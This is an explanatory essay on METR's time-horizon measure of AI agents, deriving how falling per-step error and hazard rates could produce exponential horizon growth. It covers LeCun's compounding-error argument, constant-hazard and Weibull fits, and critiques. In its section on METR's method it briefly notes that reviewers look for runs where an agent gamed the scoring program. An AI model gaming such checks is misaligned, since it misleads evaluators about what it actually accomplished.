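# Deriving exponential growth in AI time horizons from falling per-step error rates

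## What a time horizon is and what the argument tries to explain

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task that the agent completes with a given probability, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs for the task. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, which is a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They credit Richard Ngo with the earlier idea of rating AI by human working time.

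Since 2019 the time horizon of the leading models has grown roughly exponentially. One explanation, which is almost pure arithmetic, is that a long task consists of many steps, an agent fails when it gets a step wrong, and each generation of models gets steps wrong less often by about the same factor. Judging this explanation takes some care, because METR's horizon data include tasks, human completion times, and passes or failures, but not the number of steps.

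### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks with known human completion times, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66, the Software Atomic Actions, take a person between one and thirty seconds, and they let METR measure models from before 2023 that could do very little. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56. Making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

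To measure human times, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which averages the logarithms of the times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

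These people were new to each task, so an "hour" here means an hour of work for a newcomer. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

Each agent then attempts each task several times from a fresh start. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs; the later procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it measures new models, uses six. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

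The last stage is a curve fit. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to success against the logarithm of human time. In symbols, the fitted probability of success on a task of human time *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* and *β* are two numbers that the fit chooses for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

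For example, suppose an agent attempts three tasks at each of four lengths, with six runs per task, which makes 18 runs per length.

| Human time | Successes in 18 runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Each time the task length quadruples, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so doubling the length halves the odds (in the formula, *β* is 1). The odds are 2 to 1 at one hour, so they are even at two hours. This agent therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours, although none of its tasks was two hours long.

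The success threshold is the probability at which one reads the horizon off the curve. Using 50% is a choice, and a stricter threshold gives a shorter horizon from the same data. In the example, the agent has a T50 of two hours but a T80 of 30 minutes, where the curve reaches 80% success, or odds of 4 to 1. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with nearly the same rate of growth. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

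### How far to trust the number

Real results are less regular than the table. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) explains that the logistic form assumes a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. When he relaxed this assumption on METR's data, he found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, though a straight line fits reasonably well elsewhere.

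The human times are uncertain too. METR's fit treats each one as exactly known, although some rest on few attempts and others on guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the growth rate could be wrong as well, but this remains untested.

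Kwa and colleagues are likewise more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. The argument from error rates tries to explain the slope.

Time horizon estimates are least reliable for long tasks. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 take eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those (METR, 2026). The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was estimated at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable values above 16 hours. In November it published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom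 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in an agent's two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take a human. The most common misreading is that the agent can work unattended for that long. According to METR, an agent typically finishes the tasks it succeeds at several times faster than a person would, in large part because it takes fewer actions, often writing in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. Because an agent can run all night without accomplishing anything, how long it can keep running is a poor guide to its horizon.

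A two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person could do in two hours. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

The "50%" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for the argument. The agent in the table succeeded in 12 of 18 runs at one hour. It might have solved each of the three tasks four times out of six, or solved two of them every time and the third never, and the curve would be the same. METR's data fall between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An explanation based on random slips fits the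 mixed third best. A task that an agent fails every time looks more like one it doesn't know how to do.

METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of what came before. The picture of a chain fits such a task in that later work depends on earlier work, but it fits less well because there is no reason to expect the links to be equally hard.

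### The growth, and what exponential means

The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, and faster in the later years. The horizons lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against release date.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over every equal period of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it reaches 16 hours after two years and 1,024 hours after five. If it instead grew by one hour every six months, it would reach 11 hours after five years. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as from 100 hours to 200, and steady doubling appears as a straight line.

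Kwa and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, with its o3 model, from 2025, and put their 50% horizons at two seconds and 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings, which is a wide enough range that the exponential trend is more than an effect of how the data are plotted.

### Steps, errors and hazard

The explanation needs three more terms. A step is one thing an agent has to get right to continue the task, such as a command, an edit to a file, or an inference from an error message. Where one step ends and the next begins depends partly on who is counting. METR's shortest tasks are the closest to isolated steps, and Kwa and colleagues describe them as single-step tasks, but nobody divided the eight-hour tasks into such steps.

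The error rate, or per-step error rate, is the probability that the agent gets one step wrong. An error rate of 1% means one wrong step in a hundred on average. The agent recovers from many mistakes by reading the error message and trying something else. Whether it completes a task therefore depends on the fatal error rate, which is the rate of mistakes it never repairs.

The hazard rate measures the risk of failure per minute of human time instead of per step, given that the agent has not failed yet. Statisticians use the same idea for lifespans, where the hazard at age 80 is the risk of death among people who have reached 80. If each step represents two minutes of human work and one step in a hundred causes the agent to fail the task, the hazard rate is about half a percent per minute. Because these are minutes of human work, they measure how far the agent has got through the task, regardless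 of its speed. The hazard rate is more convenient for METR's data because researchers can estimate it from success rates and human times without defining a step.

### The argument

Suppose that a task is a chain of steps and that one unrepaired mistake anywhere makes the whole task fail. An agent that makes such a mistake once in 100 steps will complete a chain of about 70 steps half the time. If its successor makes one in 200, it will complete a chain of about 140 steps half the time. Per-step accuracy has risen only from 99% to 99.5%, but the length of task the agent can finish has doubled. If each step stands for a similar amount of human work, the time horizon has doubled too. If each generation of models halves the error rate of the one before, and generations arrive at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth.

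Three separate questions hide in that paragraph, and a person could accept the answer to one and reject the others.

Algebra can show whether halving the error rate doubles the time horizon exactly or only approximately, and whether it does so at an 80% success threshold as well as at 50%.

METR's early evidence on whether real tasks behave like chains of steps is mixed. Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and only 2 of o1's, which suggests that o1 was better at recovering from mistakes as well as making fewer of them. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's, and it is hard to say at which step an agent that gives up went wrong. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the comparison is only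 suggestive.

If the arithmetic is sound, it explains the exponential growth in horizons by an exponential decline in error rates, and that decline needs its own explanation. The error rate would have to fall by a constant factor at regular intervals, for example by half each time, but it could fall in other ways. If each generation instead cut it by one percentage point, from 5% to 4% to 3% and so on, the horizon would grow by a quarter, then by a third, then by a half, then double, and at zero errors it would have no limit.

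## The derivation step by step

### An argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used compounding errors to reach a pessimistic conclusion about language models. In March 2023 he spoke at a debate in New York, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, and one of his slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

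P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun (2024) repeated the formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, and judged the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), which proves a formal version: if the errors at each step are independent, the probability of a wrong result rises toward its limit exponentially fast as the number of steps grows.

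In a Twitter thread reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem. That is correct, but it is compatible with very long horizons. An agent that makes one fatal mistake per million steps on average will fail almost every task of ten million steps, but it has an even chance of finishing one of 693,000. LeCun's argument shows that, for any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of success falls toward zero as tasks get longer. Because the argument doesn't limit how small the error rate can become, it doesn't limit the length of task a future model can finish.

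### Solving for the length instead

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find how long a task can be at a fixed success rate, whereas LeCun fixed the error rate and looked at how success changes as answers get longer. The paper assumes that each step has the same chance of being right, independent of the other steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

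Write *s* for the success threshold and *H* for the horizon in steps. The horizon is the length at which the probability of a clean run has fallen to *s*:

(1 − e)^H = s

Taking the logarithm of both sides brings *H* down from the exponent:

H × ln(1 − e) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

This is their Proposition 1, except that they round *H* up to a whole step and write *p* for the accuracy 1 − e. Both logarithms are negative, so *H* is positive. When *e* is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, which gives a version one can do in one's head:

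H ≈ ln(1/s) / e

At a threshold s of 50%, ln(1/s) is 0.693, so the horizon is about 0.693 divided by the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of about 69 steps.

An agent with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and it averages 0.69 mistakes over that length. The answer isn't 100 steps, or 50, because the mistakes aren't evenly spaced. The agent makes one mistake per 100 steps on average, but some runs of 100 steps contain two or three, which leaves 37% of runs with none.

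Here are the horizons, in steps, for three error rates and three thresholds:

| Error rate per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 89 | 4 |

Every column doubles from one row to the next. Dividing a better model's horizon by a worse model's at the same threshold cancels ln(s) and leaves only the two error rates. The growth factor is therefore the same at 50%, 80% and 99%, which fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

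The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whatever the error rate. Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the formula predicts growth better than it predicts the shape of the success curve.

### From a falling error rate to a doubling time

Suppose each generation of models multiplies the error rate by a factor *r*, which is less than 1. After *g* generations the error rate is e₀ × r^g, where e₀ is the rate at the start, and the horizon is

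H ≈ (ln(1/s) / e₀) × (1/r)^g

So the horizon grows by a factor of 1/*r* per generation. If *r* is one half, the horizon doubles. If each generation removes 30% of the errors, *r* is 0.7 and the horizon grows by 43%.

The calendar version needs one more assumption, that generations arrive at regular intervals. Let *D* be the time in which the error rate halves. At time *t* the error rate is e₀ × 2^(−t/D), and since the horizon is inversely proportional to it,

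H(t) ≈ H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. The same *D* appears in both expressions, so the doubling time of the horizon equals the halving time of the error rate. With *r* at 0.7 and a new generation every four months, both are a little under eight months. A doubling time of seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, would require errors to halve every seven months.

The approximation 0.693/e is poor when error rates are high. An agent that gets half its steps wrong has a 50% horizon of exactly 1 step. At an error rate of 25% the horizon is 2.4 steps, and at 12.5% it is 5.2, so the first halving multiplies the horizon by 2.4 and the second by 2.2. The approximation overstates the horizon by about a third of a step at any error rate, which is a large error for a horizon of one step but negligible for one of 277. Halving the error rate therefore always more than doubles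 the horizon, but below an error rate of 1% the excess is under half a percent.

This algebra can't explain the faster doubling METR has seen in recent years, because the extra growth from high error rates comes at the beginning and then fades. If horizons now double faster than before, then under this model, errors must be falling faster than before.

### Why a short benchmark seems to level off

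Sinha and colleagues also run the calculation in the other direction. They take METR's exponential trend as given and ask what step accuracy would sustain it. If *t* counts doublings and the horizon starts at one step, the required accuracy is

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

At *t* = 3 the horizon is 8 steps, so the per-step accuracy must be the eighth root of one half, which is 91.7%.

| Doublings | Horizon in steps | Step accuracy needed | Gain in points |
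|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 128 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Scores on a benchmark of one-step questions would match the accuracy column. They would rise quickly and then flatten, with each generation gaining about half as many points as the one before, even though the horizon doubled every time. This is the illusion in the paper's title. Single-step accuracy does show diminishing returns, but they are a bad guide to the length of task an agent can finish.

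Measurement error makes the problem worse. Between the last two rows of the table, the agent's wrong answers fall from about 11 per 1,000 questions to about 5. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, and a few questions with faulty answer keys would obscure it.

METR's tasks had already reached this stage by early 2025. According to its announcement, *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, the models of the time succeeded at almost 100% of tasks that take people under four minutes, and at fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. A test made only of the short tasks could have measured almost no further improvement. The longest 50% horizon was then about an hour, and it has since passed five hours.

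Percentage points of accuracy are an awkward unit here. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens the 50% horizon from 6.6 steps to 7.3, while going from 98% to 99% lengthens it from 34 to 69. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting orders of magnitude of error instead, or "nines of reliability". 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine multiplies the horizon by ten.

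### From steps to minutes of human work

METR reports horizons in human time, so the formula needs a conversion. If each step stands for *m* minutes of human work, the time horizon is

T = m × H ≈ m × ln(1/s) / e

At 1% error and two minutes per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, or 138 minutes.

The division into steps is partly arbitrary, so the result should not depend on it. Suppose we count in four-minute steps, each made of two of the old ones. An agent gets a long step right only if it gets both halves right, so the error rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The horizon is now 34.5 steps of four minutes, which is again 138 minutes. The step length has doubled and the error rate has nearly doubled, but the horizon depends only on their ratio, which is approximately the hazard rate. The exact hazard rate is −ln(1 − e)/m, and the time horizon is ln(1/s) divided by it.

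Toby Ord, a philosopher, puts the idea in terms of human time in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or one twenty-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. He concludes that if the hazard rate halved every seven months, the horizon would double every seven months at every success threshold.

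Dividing a task into finer steps doesn't change its difficulty. But by treating all minutes alike, Ord also makes a factual assumption that a twenty-minute step in one task is about ten times as risky as a two-minute step in another. If the twenty-minute step is long only because it involves a lot of typing, its error rate may be no higher, and the time a human takes would then be a poor measure of the number of chances to fail.

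The hazard rate is a better quantity to track than the per-step error rate, because the fall in the error rate depends on the step length chosen. GPT-2 has a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 has one of 110 minutes. Under the derivation's assumptions, GPT-2 gets half of all two-second steps wrong and o3 gets about one in 4,800 wrong. With one-minute steps, GPT-2 would need to survive thirty two-second stretches in a row, so its error rate is within a billionth of 100%, while o3's is 0.63%. The error rate per one-minute step therefore falls by a factor of only about 160, while the hazard rate falls by a factor of 3,300 whatever the step length. So "errors halve each generation" is a safe description only when the steps are short enough for most of them to succeed. Nobody has measured these error rates, and applying one hazard rate to tasks of both two seconds and two hours is a stretch.

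Horizons can also grow because each step covers more work. Suppose a new model keeps the 1% error rate but each of its steps covers four minutes of human work instead of two, perhaps because it writes a whole function where its predecessor wrote a few lines. Its horizon doubles to 276 minutes. If the error rate halves every 14 months and the work per step doubles every 14 months, the horizon doubles every seven months. Both kinds of progress appear as a falling hazard rate in METR's success rates and human times, so telling them apart would require counting steps.

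### Other ways for the error rate to fall

The algebra works for any error rate, but the horizon grows exponentially only if the error rate falls exponentially. The following table compares three series of models whose error rates start at 10% and fall in different ways. Each cell gives the error rate and the 50% horizon in steps.

| Generation | Errors halve | Errors fall by 2 points | Errors are 10% divided by the generation number |
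|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%: 6.6 | 10%: 6.6 | 10%: 6.6 |
| 2 | 5%: 14 | 8%: 8.3 | 5%: 14 |
| 3 | 2.5%: 27 | 6%: 11 | 3.3%: 20 |
| 4 | 1.3%: 55 | 4%: 17 | 2.5%: 27 |
| 5 | 0.6%: 111 | 2%: 34 | 2%: 34 |
| 6 | 0.3%: 221 | 0%: no limit | 1.7%: 41 |

When the error rate falls by equal amounts over equal periods, the horizon grows faster and faster, becoming infinite when the rate reaches zero. The LessWrong post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* describes a common argument that relies on such an endpoint. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so if a future system will have an infinite horizon by some date, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The argument is valid, but it depends on the error rate reaching exactly zero, which never happens if the rate keeps halving.

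In the last column, the error rate follows a power law in calendar time, meaning it is proportional to time raised to some negative power. The horizon then grows as a polynomial, in this example by about seven steps per generation. It takes five more generations to double from 34 steps to 69, and the next doubling takes ten. Fogelson and colleagues instead start from a power law in the computing power used in training. They derive exponential growth in horizons because that computing power has itself grown exponentially over time.

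A floor under the error rate would be harder to notice. If the error rate has two parts, 0.1% that no training removes and 1.6% that halves every generation, the 50% horizon goes from 40 steps to 77, 138, 231, 346, 462 and 554, and it can never pass about 693. The first increase is a factor of 1.9, which would be indistinguishable from doubling on METR's data. Growth slows visibly only when the removable errors are about as rare as the permanent ones, and by then the horizon is at half its maximum. A long record of steady doubling is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling a few doublings away.

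Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every generative task has a reliability ceiling, because some uncertainty about the right output remains however good the model is. More context can remove part of that uncertainty, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task. This seems right, but it doesn't imply a floor on the per-step error rate, because ambiguity doesn't have to add errors at every step. For example, an unclear instruction at the start might ruin 5% of attempts at a task of any length. That would cap the success rate at 95% without capping the 50% time horizon. Ambiguity caps the horizon only if more of it keeps arising as the work goes on.

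*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found in experiments that larger models are more reliable per step, with diminishing returns, and that no tested model was perfectly reliable on any nontrivial task. This confirms LeCun's point that every current model fails at some length. It doesn't establish a floor on the error rate, because the rate can keep falling without reaching zero, and a steadily doubling time horizon would also come with diminishing gains in per-step accuracy.

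### A correction on LessWrong

People easily slide from "errors compound" to "progress is exponential", as an exchange on the online forum LessWrong shows. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* notes that accuracy on one-step benchmarks rises by equal amounts each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor, which critics take as a sign that scaling is a bad investment. The post argues that the value lies in long tasks, where success on *k* steps is x^k for a one-step accuracy *x*, and concludes that this success rate improves exponentially in the length of the task.

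A commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that *x*^*k*, the chance of completing *k* steps at per-step accuracy *x*, is polynomial in *x*. A function exponential in accuracy would look like *k*^*x*. Fixing a success rate *c* and solving for the number of steps gives the horizon formula again, log(*c*)/log(*x*). Steady gains in accuracy therefore make the horizon grow faster than linearly, whereas METR found exponential growth over time.

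The original claim is close to a true one, that a more accurate agent's relative advantage grows exponentially with the length of the task. An agent with 99.5% step accuracy succeeds 1.7 times as often as one with 99% on tasks of 100 steps, and about 150 times as often on tasks of 1,000 steps. But this compares two agents at one moment, so it gives no information about how fast the horizon will grow from year to year.

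"Faster than linear" describes many curves besides exponentials. If computing power grows exponentially and accuracy rises by equal amounts each time computing power multiplies by a fixed factor, errors fall by equal amounts per year, as in the middle column of the table above. The horizon then grows slowly at first, speeds up and diverges. This trend can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and even while it lasts, it wouldn't produce a straight line on METR's logarithmic axis.

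Nostalgebraist added that the analysis would probably be easier with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, than with accuracy. For an accurate agent, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the error rate by a fixed factor, so steady progress in log-odds does produce exponential growth in the horizon. Whether AI progress is steady on that scale is an empirical question.

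### The assumptions

The derivation assumes that steps are independent, that every step has the same error rate, that the agent does not correct its mistakes, and that the error rate falls by a constant factor.

The horizon formula needs a weaker assumption than independence between steps. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on METR's data, Ududec starts with a product that holds whether or not steps are independent. The chance of completing a task equals the chance of getting step one right, times the chance of getting step two right given that step one went well, and so on through the last step. The horizon formula follows if each conditional chance equals 1 − e. What the agent does after a fatal mistake makes no difference, since the task has already failed.

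An agent's average accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose one agent makes errors independently at a rate of 1%, while another makes them in bursts of ten, with a burst starting once in 1,000 steps. Both get about 1% of their steps wrong, but about 37% of the first agent's 100-step runs have no errors, compared with about 90% of the second's. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the general point that LeCun's version of the formula is tight when errors are independent and loose otherwise. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports in *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* that by September 2025 LeCun's slide included the words "assuming independence of errors".

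The derivation doesn't need the same error rate at every step, as long as the mixture of easy and hard steps stays the same throughout the task. The average error rate then replaces *e*, and the horizon still doubles if every kind of step becomes half as risky. But if the risk changes systematically as a task goes on, halving it everywhere no longer doubles the horizon. Dividing the hazard rate by some number multiplies every horizon by that number only if the hazard rate is constant, so Forethought's essay is wrong to state that this holds whatever the shape of the success curve.

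The evidence is mixed on how the risk changes during a task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, average step accuracy falls from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy declines over a task. These averages include steps that agents took after they had already gone wrong, so they don't isolate the probability used in the formula. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has abandoned the constant hazard rate for METR's tasks and now believes that the risk on them declines as a task goes on.

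The assumption that errors can't be repaired matters less than it seems to, because *e* can stand for fatal errors only. An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five has a fatal error rate of 1%. If its successor makes just as many mistakes but repairs nine out of ten, the fatal error rate is 0.5% and the horizon doubles. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and asks whether errors are independent and impossible to recover from when a program checks the model's work. METR's agents often have such a check, since they can run their code. Using the fatal error rate for *e* works only if the agent's ability to repair mistakes stays constant during a task.

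Exponential growth in horizons depends on the error rate falling by a constant factor in each period. Dropping the other three assumptions makes the relation between errors and horizons messier, and the doubling time may then differ from the halving time. But growth is no longer exponential if the error rate falls by equal amounts, levels off at a floor or follows a power law in time, as the series for those cases show. The formula doesn't establish that errors fall by a constant factor. Sinha and colleagues obtained their doubling curve by solving for the accuracy that would produce METR's trend, so the curve isn't evidence that accuracy improves in that way. That evidence has to come from how models are built and trained, or from counting their errors directly.

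## How success falls with task length, and what that does to the derivation

The derivation assumes that each minute of human work in a task carries the same risk that the agent will fail. This implies a particular success curve, the plot of an agent's success probability against task length, so one can check the assumption against METR's data.

### A half-life for agents

If the hazard rate is constant, success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord compares this to radioactive decay and calls that amount the agent's half-life. It equals the 50% horizon, T50:

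P(success) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon therefore can't get a two-day horizon by doing a day's work twice.

The formula also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success rates, such as the 0.32 already derived for the 80% horizon. By this formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

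Ord checked the 80% figure on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon in METR's original data. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.32, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. Overall, they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, though better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number and the logistic has two. However, he compared the fits only by eye and asked for a formal test.

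The growth rates also fit his model. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the 50% and 80% horizons should both double every seven months. METR's 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and its 80% horizon every 213.

Human success rates didn't fit a constant hazard. The people METR timed succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the strongest people in the group may account for most of the successes on long tasks.

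In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) found what they call moderate support for the exponential. They analyzed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. They measured a problem's length by the geometric mean of its five fastest human solution times. After they grouped problems of similar length, an exponential curve accounted for 92% of the variation in log success for the median system.

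Holmes and Schmitt point out that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one correct mathematical idea rather than getting through a long derivation without error. If success decays exponentially there too, the decay probably has little to do with chains of steps. A decent exponential fit on METR's tasks would then be only weak evidence that agents fail there by making an error in one of many steps.

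### The Weibull refit

The usual next step after a constant hazard is the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here *λ* is the scale parameter, in minutes, and *κ* is the shape parameter. When *κ* is 1, the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard falls as *t* grows if *κ* is below 1 and rises if *κ* is above 1. When *κ* is 0.6, the hazard at minute 60 is about a fifth of the hazard at minute 1.

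In a January 2026 blog post, Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. He found a shape parameter of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports. The human figure accounts for the result that puzzled Ord, because a Weibull curve with shape 0.37 and a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he writes that the better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. He reads the values as clustering around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones. Progress appears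 almost entirely as growth in the scale *λ*.

For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a shape below 1 succeeds more often on long tasks and less often on short ones than an agent with a constant hazard. If the horizon is one hour, a constant hazard gives success rates of 0.4% on eight-hour tasks and 99% on one-minute tasks. A shape of 0.6 gives 9% and 94%.

Rejecting the exponential doesn't establish the Weibull. Ord reports that Hamilton found METR's logistic curve fits slightly better. In a research note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry came to a similar view. He hid one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the rest, and checked its predictions on the hidden family. The Weibull did about as well as the standard logistic. A logistic with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that the differences in slope between models are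 mostly noise.

Noise in the human times also flattens success curves. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. If a task recorded as ten minutes really takes an hour, agents will fail it more often than other ten-minute tasks, which lowers the short end of the curve. Imprecise timing is therefore probably part of the reason for a fitted shape below 1.

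### Halving a hazard that changes

Dividing the hazard rate by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by that factor only if the hazard is constant. Ord's half-life essay states that this works for any success curve, because the division stretches the whole curve sideways. If that were true, the derivation wouldn't need a constant hazard.

Let A(t) be the accumulated hazard, the total of the hazard rates from the start of the task up to minute *t*. The chance of getting that far is exp(−A(t)), so the horizon *T* at threshold *s* is the length at which

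A(T) = ln(1/s)

Now divide the hazard rate by *c* at every minute. The accumulated hazard is divided by *c* as well, and the new horizon T′ satisfies

A(T′) = c × ln(1/s) = c × A(T)

With *c* equal to 2, the agent can continue until it has accumulated twice as much of the old hazard as before. If the hazard is constant, that takes twice as many minutes. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, it takes more than twice as many, because the later minutes are safer than the earlier ones. If the hazard rises, it takes less than twice as many. For T′ to equal *c* × *T* at every threshold and for every factor *c*, A(cT) must always equal c × A(T). Only a straight line through the origin has that property, and the accumulated hazard follows such a line only when the hazard rate is constant.

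For the Weibull curve, A(t) is (t/λ)^κ, and solving for the new horizon gives

T′ = c^(1/κ) × T

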